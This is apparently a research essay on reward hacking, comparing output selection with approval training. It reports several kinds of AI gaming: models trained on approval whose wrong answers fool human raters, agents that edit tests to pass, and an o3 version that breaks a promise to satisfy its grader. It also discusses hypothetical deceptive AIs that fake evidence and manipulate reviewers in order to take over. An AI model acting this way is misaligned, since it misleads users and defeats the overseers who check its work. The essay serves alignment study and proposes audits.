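Selection and training produce the same share of fakes when the reward is log P(approved | text) with a KL penalty of weight β = 1, or when verdicts are fixed and we count only the approved outputs. This also requires that the model can represent the conditioned distribution and that training reaches it. If truth and rating are jointly normal, training on the raw score with a KL penalty gives the same average truth as filtering does at the same average rating. In these cases a developer can choose between the methods by cost, and any reduction in fakes must come from better raters or a better base distribution.

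Selection is milder if the score is unbounded and a few fakes have enormous scores, because best-of-n can multiply a fake's probability by at most n. It is also milder if training collapses onto a false but approved pattern that is easy to produce, or improves the model's persuasive skill but not its honest skill. These advantages apply to a single round of selection from a fixed base distribution. A developer who filters and retrains fifty times loses most of them, even without running a reinforcement learning algorithm.

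If honest skill is the more efficient way to win approval, training can do better than selection at the same rating.

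## Experiments that measured approval against quality

The theory describes when selection and training should produce the same share of fakes, but not how far real models depart from it. To find out, researchers need both a rating and a separate measure of quality for the same texts. They have used larger reward models, answer keys and fact-checkers to measure quality, and that choice limits what each experiment can show.

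### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement in 2022. They needed more human ratings than they could afford, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They used its choices on 100,000 pairs of responses to train and test "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then applied best-of-n or reinforcement learning to a language model, using only a proxy's scores, and recorded the gold model's scores for the results. The proxy score corresponds to approval and the gold score to quality.

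As they pushed harder on the proxy score, the gold score first rose and then fell. Two formulas describe its path. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, and the base model's average gold score is zero, then

gold score under best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

gold score under reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d).

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how much the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. This β is not the weight of a KL penalty.

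The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the divergence. If quality peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws, the whole gain is lost at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak, but training can reach that point without drawing millions of samples for each text.

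Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000. The formula then accurately predicted the gold scores for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the base model, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality declined less. More rating data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy of any size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

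Independent, normal errors in the proxy would not have caused a decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to extremal Goodhart.

### Equal divergence and equal approval

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce both the gains and the damage. In best-of-n, the divergence grows only roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the previous step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some changes to a model also increase the divergence without affecting either score.

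Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning look much more alike at equal proxy scores, which is the fairer comparison for someone who wants a certain level of approval. Early on, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, so selection gave better quality for the same approval. But reinforcement learning later reached a higher peak gold score. This is weak evidence that selection is milder at modest levels of approval, and evidence that it is not milder at every level.

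These runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. The penalty worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, so it doesn't refute the theoretical argument that a penalty preserves the correlation between rating and quality.

Fresh ratings might do more. Suppose a developer splits the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on the current outputs before each one. If the same curve applies to every stage and the distances add up, the total gold score is

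k × (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k).

New ratings therefore add β × d × log k. They reduce the loss from β but leave α unchanged, so any shortfall due to plain noise in the ratings remains. This calculation relies on the fitted curve, which does not hold for very short stages, so it must fail for large k.

The experiment cannot show people being fooled, because it defines quality as the gold model's score. A response with an invented reference counts as good if the gold model scores it highly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second gap, between what raters choose and what they want, and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their curves measure how well a small model imitates a larger one, and don't show the errors that both models share with human raters.

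### Later tests with model judges

Quality also rises and then falls without a separate reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one from the dataset.

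When the limits on divergence were looser, the win rate rose and then fell, often peaking after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model was affected most. Such methods easily exploit length, but correcting for it during training did not prevent the decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape they had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. So we may not be able to infer much about the method from the exact formula.

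The same pattern appears in recent work that uses selection alone. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) compares a proxy reward with a "true" reward as the number of samples, n, goes from 1 to 1,024. Both best-of-n and its soft version consistently lost true reward at large n. According to Yu and colleagues, earlier work found that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Human raters before and after training

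To test whether people are fooled, an experiment needs human raters and answers that the researchers can check. The study by Wen and colleagues had both, and its raters accepted far more of the wrong answers after the model was trained for approval. The researchers also measured how this training affected total approval and the raters' overall judgement.

The 35 readers and ten student programmers judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's untimed verdicts on similar answers, and another on users' comparisons of chatbots from the public site Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

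| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases, so almost none of the extra approval reflected more accurate answers. In the first case, raters choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They were also more confident in their mistakes, and on the reading task they approved more wrong answers with complete certainty.

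Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three cases, so the effect doesn't seem to come from a gullible few. Laziness doesn't seem to explain it either, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The programming reward may have partly determined the outcome, because it imitated the raters' weakness. The raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49), and almost as strongly as they did with each other (0.63). But a reward model that learned from these raters would probably pick up the same weakness. The objection applies less to the Chatbot Arena result, since that reward model had learned from different people judging different questions.

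Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled the raters far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. But the raters never judged outputs selected from the original model, so the study doesn't show whether filtering for the same approval would have misled them less.

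### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested selection separately from training. British adults discussed political issues with a model that argued for a given position, and they stated how much they agreed with the position before and after. A change of mind resembles approval in that the speaker wants it and a false claim can produce it as well as a true one, though it is not quite a verdict on the text. A model with web search rated the accuracy of the claims, and on a subset its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

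In the second of three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, in four conditions. In the first, they left the model unchanged. In the second, they generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. In the third, they fine-tuned the model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The fourth combined the two methods.

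Selection from an unchanged model increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations produced no significant gain in persuasion (0.26 points), but it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points.

The fine-tuning result is less surprising because the conversations came from the first experiment, whose models included GPT-4o. The Llama models may have become more accurate by imitating a better model. The result doesn't show that a model would become more accurate by training on its own most persuasive replies. Fine-tuning also barely increased persuasion, so the experiment can't show how the two methods compare when they are equally persuasive.

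The loss of accuracy from selection was small considering how much selection could change the model's replies. Over an average conversation of seven turns, choosing among 12 replies at each turn can make a particular series of replies up to 36 million times as likely. That bound allows a very large loss of accuracy, but the actual loss depends on how strongly persuasiveness and inaccuracy are correlated in the model's own replies.

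Persuasiveness and inaccuracy seem to go together mainly because persuasive replies contain more factual claims. Selection added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation, and across the different prompting strategies each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Asking for more information had the same side effect on a larger scale. When prompted to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

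False claims did not appear to be persuasive because they were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to make up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but persuasion did not increase. Selection probably let false claims through because it favored replies with a lot of information. A judge who checked a few claims per reply might therefore remove many false claims without making the model much less persuasive.

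Selection had less effect on commercial models, adding 0.63 points of persuasion on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so there is less difference between the replies to choose from. If so, the training that companies already do limits both the benefit and the harm of selecting afterwards.

Such training can reduce accuracy more than selection does. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Per point of persuasion gained, its accuracy fell more than three times as much as that of the Llama models did through selection. The comparison is rough because the models differ and OpenAI has not disclosed what it rewarded in training.

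### Fine-tuning on what an audience preferred

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a single round of selection and training. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote two versions each of sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers with different biographies, who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou fine-tuned the models on the majority's choices and tested them on new material. GPT-4o then compared each message with its source to look for false or misleading content.

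The table shows the results for truthfulness. The last column is how far above 50% the fine-tuned model's win rate was against the original.

| Messages | Model | Misleading or false before | Misleading or false after | Gain in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 0.08 points |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 6.26 points |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 2.41 points |
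| Campaign statements | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 4.16 points |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 5.44 points |
| Social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 2.82 points |

Falsehood increased in five of the six cases, but not in proportion to the gain in approval. Llama's sales pitches gained the most approval and became only slightly more misleading. Qwen's pitches gained almost no approval, but the share of misleading ones rose by more than half. That is only about five more pitches out of 1,024.

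El and Zou did not report how often the preferred versions in the training data were false, which would have shown the effect of selection alone. Choosing the preferred of two drafts makes no text more than twice as likely, so a model that exactly imitated the chosen drafts could at most double its rate of falsehood. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 41, more than the 34 that doubling would give. Chance could explain the excess, but fine-tuning may also have made the model more prone to falsehood than the chosen drafts were.

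Approval rose less than it would have if the model had imitated the preferred drafts exactly. If an audience ranks messages consistently, the better of two drafts beats a third draft two times out of three, a gain of 16.7 points over the 50% expected by chance. The largest gain in the table is 6.26 points. Noisy preferences account for some of the difference, but the model also seems to have learned only part of what the audience liked.

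A second method also trained the models to predict the simulated readers' comments. It usually won more approval, and raised the share of false posts from Qwen to 4.79%. In one example, this method led a model to advertise a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Real people also preferred pitches from a Llama model trained this way in 520 of 925 comparisons with the original model.

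Training on approved text can make a model more or less truthful, depending on what its raters like. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Fine-tuning on the preferred drafts again increased approval in all six cases, and misleading sales pitches again became more common. But false campaign statements and social media posts became less common in three of four cases, with a relative increase of only 2% in the fourth.

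Selection can also raise success without a visible increase in cheating. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents on multi-step tasks, with a selector model choosing each action from several candidates based on apparent progress. A judge found cheating, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution, in only 17 of the 2,300 attempts that passed the final check. No setting with selection had a cheating rate significantly different from its baseline.

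The low base rate probably explains much of this, since selection can only amplify what the model already does. But there were at most three cases of cheating in any setting, so the comparison could easily have missed a doubling of the cheating rate. The judge also looked only for deliberate shortcuts, so the comparison leaves out honest attempts that passed the check but were wrong.

### Learning to side with the grader

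Reinforcement learning may also change what a model aims for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, tracked this change by testing versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one case, a user asked a late version for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the request to satisfy the grader.

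Behaviour alone usually cannot reveal this tendency, because a model that aims to be helpful and one that aims for a good grade act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Højmark and colleagues separated the two aims by changing what the model believed about the grader and other parties. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader wanted one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership or the users, wanted the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these wishes swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any model behaved. If both copies do what their documents say the grader wants, the grader's wishes are guiding their behaviour.

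The experiments started with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model followed the grader more often than earlier ones, though the trend was strong in some tasks and uncertain in others. The results changed much less between versions when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved.

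A test of honesty gave a clearer result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish its task without it. When a late version of the model believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, it broke its promise 87% of the time. When those two preferences were swapped, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of what the model believed the grader rewarded had therefore grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

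Højmark and colleagues examined whether later versions absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so recalled them more often, and judged that neither explanation accounted for the change. But the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the grader was automated.

Selecting outputs from a fixed model cannot cause this kind of change, because the model learns nothing about the judge when its drafts are rejected. Fine-tuning the model on the selected drafts can. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues built a model that tries to please graders. They told a model to act on the grader's behalf, kept only the attempts that did so, removed the instruction from its reasoning and fine-tuned it on the result. In one test against users' preferences, the grader's wishes shifted this model's behaviour by 81 percentage points.

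Selection also carries over the effects of earlier training. Most models sampled today have already gone through reinforcement learning, so their base distribution may include text tailored to a grader. Telling such a model that experts will rate its answer could then hint at what to aim for, as well as describe the text. That would make a prompt that asserts approval riskier for this model than for one trained only to predict text.

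### The missing comparison

No experiment published in 2026 seems to have compared selection and training at equal human approval while measuring whether the texts were true. Gao and colleagues' comparison at equal proxy scores comes closest, but it used no human raters and no independent measure of truth.

A related study, *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, October 2026), shows why it matters which outputs researchers check for quality. It considers a judge that is right about typical outputs but overrates many different rare ones. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, and the judge scores each bad output one point above the good ones. If experts label 1,000 outputs from the base model, they will find about one bad output, and correcting its score leaves the others overrated. Training the model to maximize the judge's score, with a KL penalty of weight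 0.1, then multiplies the odds of a bad output by about 22,000, so about 96% of outputs are bad.

Best-of-n needs about 3,100 draws to do the same damage in this example. But the average score depends only on the share of bad outputs, so the two methods do equal damage at equal approval. In experiments on clinical notes and flattery, Dandapanthula and colleagues found that correcting the judge on outputs that training would favour reduced the problem, while correcting it on ordinary outputs left the problem in place. Their experiments compared ways of choosing texts for experts to label and did not compare selection with training.

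The programming task of Wen and colleagues would suit the missing comparison. Researchers could take programs from the original model, keep those that pass the two simplest tests, and show them to raters alongside programs from the trained model that pass the same tests. Since the verdict is a fixed yes or no, ideal training would produce the same mixture of programs as filtering. If the trained model's wrong programs fooled more raters than the original model's, training would have added something that filtering did not, perhaps the tangled code that made errors hard to find.

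Filtering alone might account for part of the rise in wrong programs approved, from 29.6% to 47.9%, because a wrong program that passes easy tests is harder to catch than one that fails them. Without raters' verdicts on the filtered programs, we cannot tell how much.

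## Asking for work better than any human author's

The models in these experiments wrote the kinds of programs, summaries and answers that people also write. Suppose a user instead asks for a proof that no mathematician has managed to write, and adds that experts judged it correct. No known author could plausibly have written it, so a model that predicts text has to infer what kind of author did. The author could be a mathematician of unprecedented talent, or someone much better at convincing experts than at mathematics.

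Bayes' rule applies to authors as well as to texts, so the answer depends on how common each type of author is and how often its texts win approval.

As long as ordinary people can meet a condition, making it stricter mostly selects their better or luckier work. Once the condition is too strict for them to meet, it selects different authors. Even a very rare type of author can then dominate if it is the only type that meets the condition easily.

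### Three candidates called Alice

Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, imagines a prompt in which Alice introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher and answers questions in an interview. She does well on a benchmark of research tasks. Jermyn lists three characters who could be giving the answers:

- Aligned Alice is extremely capable and genuinely wants to help.
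- Confused Alice is a human who believes she is the best but is overconfident, and happened to do well on the benchmark.
- Deceptive Alice is an AI that wants to turn the world into paperclips, a stock example of a misaligned goal, and is playing along until it can.

All three pass the benchmark, so their scores don't distinguish them. To make Confused Alice less likely, Jermyn adds Alice's proofs of 132 theorems to the prompt. Someone who was merely lucky on the benchmark is very unlikely to have written these proofs. But people have already proved these theorems, so the proofs cannot show that Alice is much more capable than the best humans.

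Jermyn therefore tries a stronger condition, in which Alice claims to have solved 47 open problems, and three proof-checking programs and seven well-regarded researchers have confirmed her solutions. The user can write this prompt without knowing any of the solutions, because it reports only that they were confirmed. The 132 proofs were in the prompt itself, so their author had to be able to produce them. The report of confirmations could be true even if Alice solved nothing, since, as Jermyn points out, she could have taken over the world and manipulated the researchers and the proof checkers. Asking for seven confirmations instead of one hardly helps if she influenced all seven researchers.

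Some invented numbers show how the conditions shift the weight. Suppose that for every 1,000,000 texts by Confused Alice that fit the opening of the prompt, there are 10,000 by Aligned Alice and 10 by Deceptive Alice. In this example, Aligned Alice is an exceptional human, and Deceptive Alice is a far more capable AI that meets every condition. Confused Alice passes the benchmark 1% of the time, then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the proofs and practically no chance of solving the open problems. Aligned Alice always passes the benchmark, produces the proofs half the time, and then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving the open problems.

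| Conditions so far | Confused Alice | Aligned Alice | Deceptive Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the prompt | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Adding the benchmark | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Adding the 132 proofs | 0.2% | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| Adding the 47 open problems | about 0% | 5% | 95% |

A user who stops after the 132 proofs almost certainly gets work by Aligned Alice. Asking for one more impressive achievement makes Deceptive Alice the likely author, although her initial probability was one in 100,000.

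Jermyn suggests exposing Deceptive Alice with honeypots, which are conditions that give her a reason to reveal herself. In one version, humanity has promised, at great sacrifice, to give control of all military hardware to any AI that passes a superhuman test. A deceptive AI should accept the offer and an aligned one should decline. The user can then ask the model what people in that world observe. An offer this generous might look like a trap, so Jermyn also tries vaguer and more plausible ones. But he sees no way to rule out an Alice who commits to harm so gradual that nobody would trace it to her, so the absence of a visible takeover also fits both Alices.

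### Predicting a malign AI

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues generalize the argument with an example from chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer.

They saw a possible early sign of this in OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a language model. It wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it by saying that an AI wrote it. When they asked for the author's name at the top of the article instead, the model gave "Sophia". The article's prose may have changed the model's prediction of the author, but fine-tuning may also have taught the model to describe itself as an AI.

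An AI author is dangerous if it writes to manipulate its readers. Suppose the condition is that a full solution to the alignment problem appears within a year. Human researchers are very unlikely to manage that. A malign superintelligence that publishes a false solution to mislead people is also unlikely, but the model has to compare the two explanations. The training data need not contain any text by such an AI, as long as the model gives its existence some probability. That probability rises with every achievement that humans could hardly have managed.

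Hubinger and colleagues argue that this limits how improbable a condition can be and still be safe. If a malign AI knows what users will ask for and can fake any observation, P(approved | malign AI) is about one. Its share of the approved texts is then about P(malign AI) / P(approved), so the actual rate of fakes roughly equals the earlier upper limit.

Suppose the model gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that such an AI already exists. If people would achieve the requested feat once in 1,000 tries, the AI is the author about 1% of the time. If they would achieve it once in 100,000 tries, that rises to 50%, and at once in 10 million it is 99%. If the AI could stage the evidence only a tenth of the time, human success would have to be ten times rarer to give the same percentages. Asking for more witnesses and testimonials doesn't help if the AI can stage those too, because they make the human explanation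 less likely without affecting the staged one.

The risk also accumulates over repeated requests. If each output has a 1% chance of coming from the malign AI, a user who collects 100 independent outputs has a 63% chance of receiving at least one such output. Feeding each output into the next request is worse, because each round makes the condition stricter. A year's research that appears overnight is less plausible than the same research appearing after a year.

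Jermyn made a similar argument in 2022 about quantilizers that use a generative model as their base distribution. Suppose the task is to invent a medical technology. Mild selection returns the work of a very good biologist. Stricter selection could return that biologist's best idea, the work of a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or the work of a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The quantilizer's limit on harm still holds, but stricter selection weakens it and makes unusual authors more likely.

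### Optimization at second hand

If the imagined author is trying to win approval, conditioning indirectly brings in explicit optimization for approval, even though the user hasn't trained the model to win it or searched for a text that does. The model predicts what such an author would publish after anticipating the experts' objections and revising until the experts were satisfied.

The resulting fakes are selected to pass rather than approved by chance. In the earlier mathematical example, the rater approved 5% of convincing fakes. An author who can predict the rater's verdicts and considers 100 different fakes has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that passes. Three independent raters are a good defence against accidents, because they would all approve a random convincing fake only once in 8,000 times. But an author who can predict all three would find a fake that passes after considering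 about 8,000 drafts on average. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the problem has changed from regressional to adversarial Goodhart.

This optimization is limited by the model's abilities. A model that cannot write a convincing false proof doesn't gain the ability by predicting a superintelligence. It also has only its existing estimate of what raters like, whereas training against real verdicts keeps correcting that estimate. Second-hand optimization may therefore be much weaker than direct training. Hubinger and colleagues still consider it dangerous. They compare it to taking advice from a human who is trying hard to act like a malign superintelligence, which is unwise even though the person has only human abilities.

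### Is a deceiver the likeliest author?

One commenter on Jermyn's post feared that very unlikely worlds would mostly contain deceptive AIs that stage strange events so that a model will simulate them. Someone replied that the model's expectations come from its training data, and asked why they should favour this story over people doing something odd. Hubinger and colleagues mention another innocent explanation, that the model infers a world where alignment research is more advanced, which would limit how strange its explanations need to be.

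The Alice example also leaves out a helpful AI as capable as Deceptive Alice. If we add one that is four times as common, Deceptive Alice's final share falls from 95% to 20%. Further praise cannot change the four-to-one ratio, because both AIs would earn it, so the ratio depends on the prior probability the model assigns to each kind of AI.

Training data can change that expectation considerably. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action for an AI assistant.

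| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Part of the effect remained after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

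These results support the objection that a learned prior doesn't necessarily favour deceivers, although they also suggest that ordinary web text makes misaligned AI characters fairly common. The questions were about what an assistant would do in a described situation, so they didn't test how the model infers who wrote an apparently superhuman proof.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) gives a 1–5% chance that training on prediction alone will produce a catastrophically misaligned model, down from 5–10% about two years earlier. But he still expects more capable models to draw on different characters. A weak model can play an AI from fiction but is bad at playing a real superintelligence, so reinforcement learning favours the fictional characters. As the model improves, the same training may favour its best guess at how real superintelligences behave, whether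 aligned or misaligned. Hubinger predicts that the misaligned versions would be harder to detect than those seen so far, which he says have been easy to identify and which often state their bad intentions openly.

### Do models imagine authors at all?

Another commenter on Jermyn's post doubted that a model would simulate anyone. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein without simulating how it folds, and a language model might likewise write a proof without representing its author. The reply was that the argument requires only predictions that look as if they came from a simulation. This weaker assumption still requires the model's output to reflect differences between possible authors.

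There is some evidence that it does. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reviews experiments in which narrow training changed a model's apparent character. A model trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm humans. Another, trained to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. In both cases, a person who did one would be more likely to do the other. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the broader misbehaviour did not appear, presumably because following such a request reveals nothing bad about the author.

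But Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to treat all fine-tuning as conditioning on evidence about an author. Models also make mistakes that fit no plausible character, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues suspect the model is trying to portray a character but lacks the ability to do it well. In any case, inferring a careless or old-fashioned writer from many examples is much easier than inferring a hidden superintelligence from one improbable claim.

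Extreme requests can fail even if the model isn't simulating an author. *Decision Transformer* (2021) describes a system that learns from recorded games and takes a target score as an input. In Seaquest, an Atari game, asking for more than the highest score in the data produced higher scores. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that training doesn't constrain what such a system does when the target is far above anything in the data.

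The survey also describes a problem in games of chance. Suppose one move always earns 60 points, and another earns 100 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. A system asked for 100 points chooses the gamble, although it averages only 10 points. The records of 100-point games all contain that move, and they leave out the players who tried it and lost. This is closer to Confused Alice than to Deceptive Alice, since the system imitates people who were lucky.

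### Staying within the human range

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that users could ask for less. If a human could plausibly have written the requested text, the model is unlikely to predict a malign AI author. They also advise against asking for more than the model can deliver, because the extra demand makes an AI author more likely without improving the work. A user could try increasingly strict conditions and stop when the results no longer improve, but would have to measure quality rather than approval. In the Alice example, the user might stop after the 132 proofs.

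Models can sometimes outperform every person whose work they were trained on, even without being asked for superhuman work. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on chess games from the website Lichess, using only players rated up to a chosen limit. Models trained with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500 when run at a very low temperature, which makes a model nearly always choose the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

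In the idealized setting that Zhang and colleagues analyze, ordinary sampling cannot outperform the best player, because each move comes from a random player and the expected result is the average of the players' results. Low temperature works more like a majority vote. If 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among six worse ones, ordinary sampling produces the best move 40% of the time and low temperature produces it every time.

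The method removes only errors that the players don't share. If half of them make the same mistake, sampling at low temperature reproduces it every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues connect this to a lack of diversity in its data. Voting is also easier in chess, where a position offers only a few moves, than in mathematics, where two correct proofs of the same theorem may share hardly a sentence. Still, the experiment shows that a model can produce better work than the humans in its data without imitating an imagined genius or deceiver.

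### The authors of 2026

When Jermyn wrote about Alice, a language model's base distribution came almost entirely from human writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. They analyzed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for errors in their AI-text detectors. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, measured by links from other sites, and 27.5% on the least central.

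The crawlable web is a main source of training text, so these pages change which authors a model is likely to infer. Suppose an AI-written page is ten times as likely as a human one to meet some condition. If AI pages are 1% of the training text, they account for about 9% of the texts that meet it. That share rises to 57% if AI pages are 11.6% of the training text, and to 76% if they are 24%. Real training sets may contain less AI text, because developers filter the web, and many of the pages that Visokay and colleagues counted have human authors who used AI for editing.

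Most of these AI authors are presumably ordinary assistants, not hidden superintelligences. But developers commonly train assistants on human approval, and Wen and colleagues found that this training can make wrong answers more convincing. New base models can therefore learn from text that earlier models optimized for approval. Marks and colleagues note that information about earlier assistants already seems to influence the characters current ones play.

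Deployed models have usually had such training too, and post-training can bias their predictions. Marks and colleagues showed this with a text in which a user announces a coin flip to decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. When the model continued the user's words, it gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many such pairs, the version without post-training typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. Post-training could also bias a model's prediction of what an approved proof looks like.

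Marks and colleagues also consider a model that learns to switch between characters until one of them engages the user. The model would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters wanted it. If the goal were approval instead, choosing the author would itself be a form of explicit optimization. They present such switching as a possibility and have not shown that current models do it.

Capable AI systems also complicate the original argument about malign AIs. A model asked for a new mathematical result can now attribute it to a system like the agent that Feng and colleagues tested, which solved some open problems and made many mistakes. In the earlier calculation, if such systems raise the odds of an innocent explanation from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, the malign AI's share falls from 99% to 1%. But their existence may also make a malign AI seem more likely, and if its probability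 rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, its share rises to 50%.

Asking a generative model for human-level work still makes it unlikely to imitate a malign superintelligence, but no longer ensures that it will imitate a human. Developers train assistants to write clear, confident answers to ordinary questions, so someone who requests good human-level work in 2026 may get an imitation of an assistant trained for approval.

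## Checking approved texts and finding a better condition

Ratings can't show how many approved texts are fakes, because the fakes have good ratings too. Estimating that number requires an audit, a slower and more reliable check that played no part in choosing the texts. For a long proof, a specialist might spend two days checking every step. That would take far too long for thousands of candidates, but it may be feasible for sixty.

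### Running an audit

1. Choose the check before generating anything, and keep its results away from the model, the raters and whoever writes the prompts.
2. Draw a random sample of the approved texts. People left to choose for themselves tend to pick the most exciting texts or the most suspicious ones, and neither kind represents the rest.
3. Draw a second random sample from the model's output before any selection. Mix the two samples, so that the auditors don't know which texts the raters approved.
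4. Compute the share of fakes among the approved texts, with its uncertainty, and compare the share of good texts in the two samples.
5. Repeat at several levels of strictness.

The second sample shows whether approval is helping. If 48 of 60 approved texts turn out to be good, but so do 45 of 60 unselected ones, chance could easily explain the difference. The comparison works best on tasks that the model often gets right. If only one output in a million is a real solution, the unselected sample will almost certainly contain only failures.

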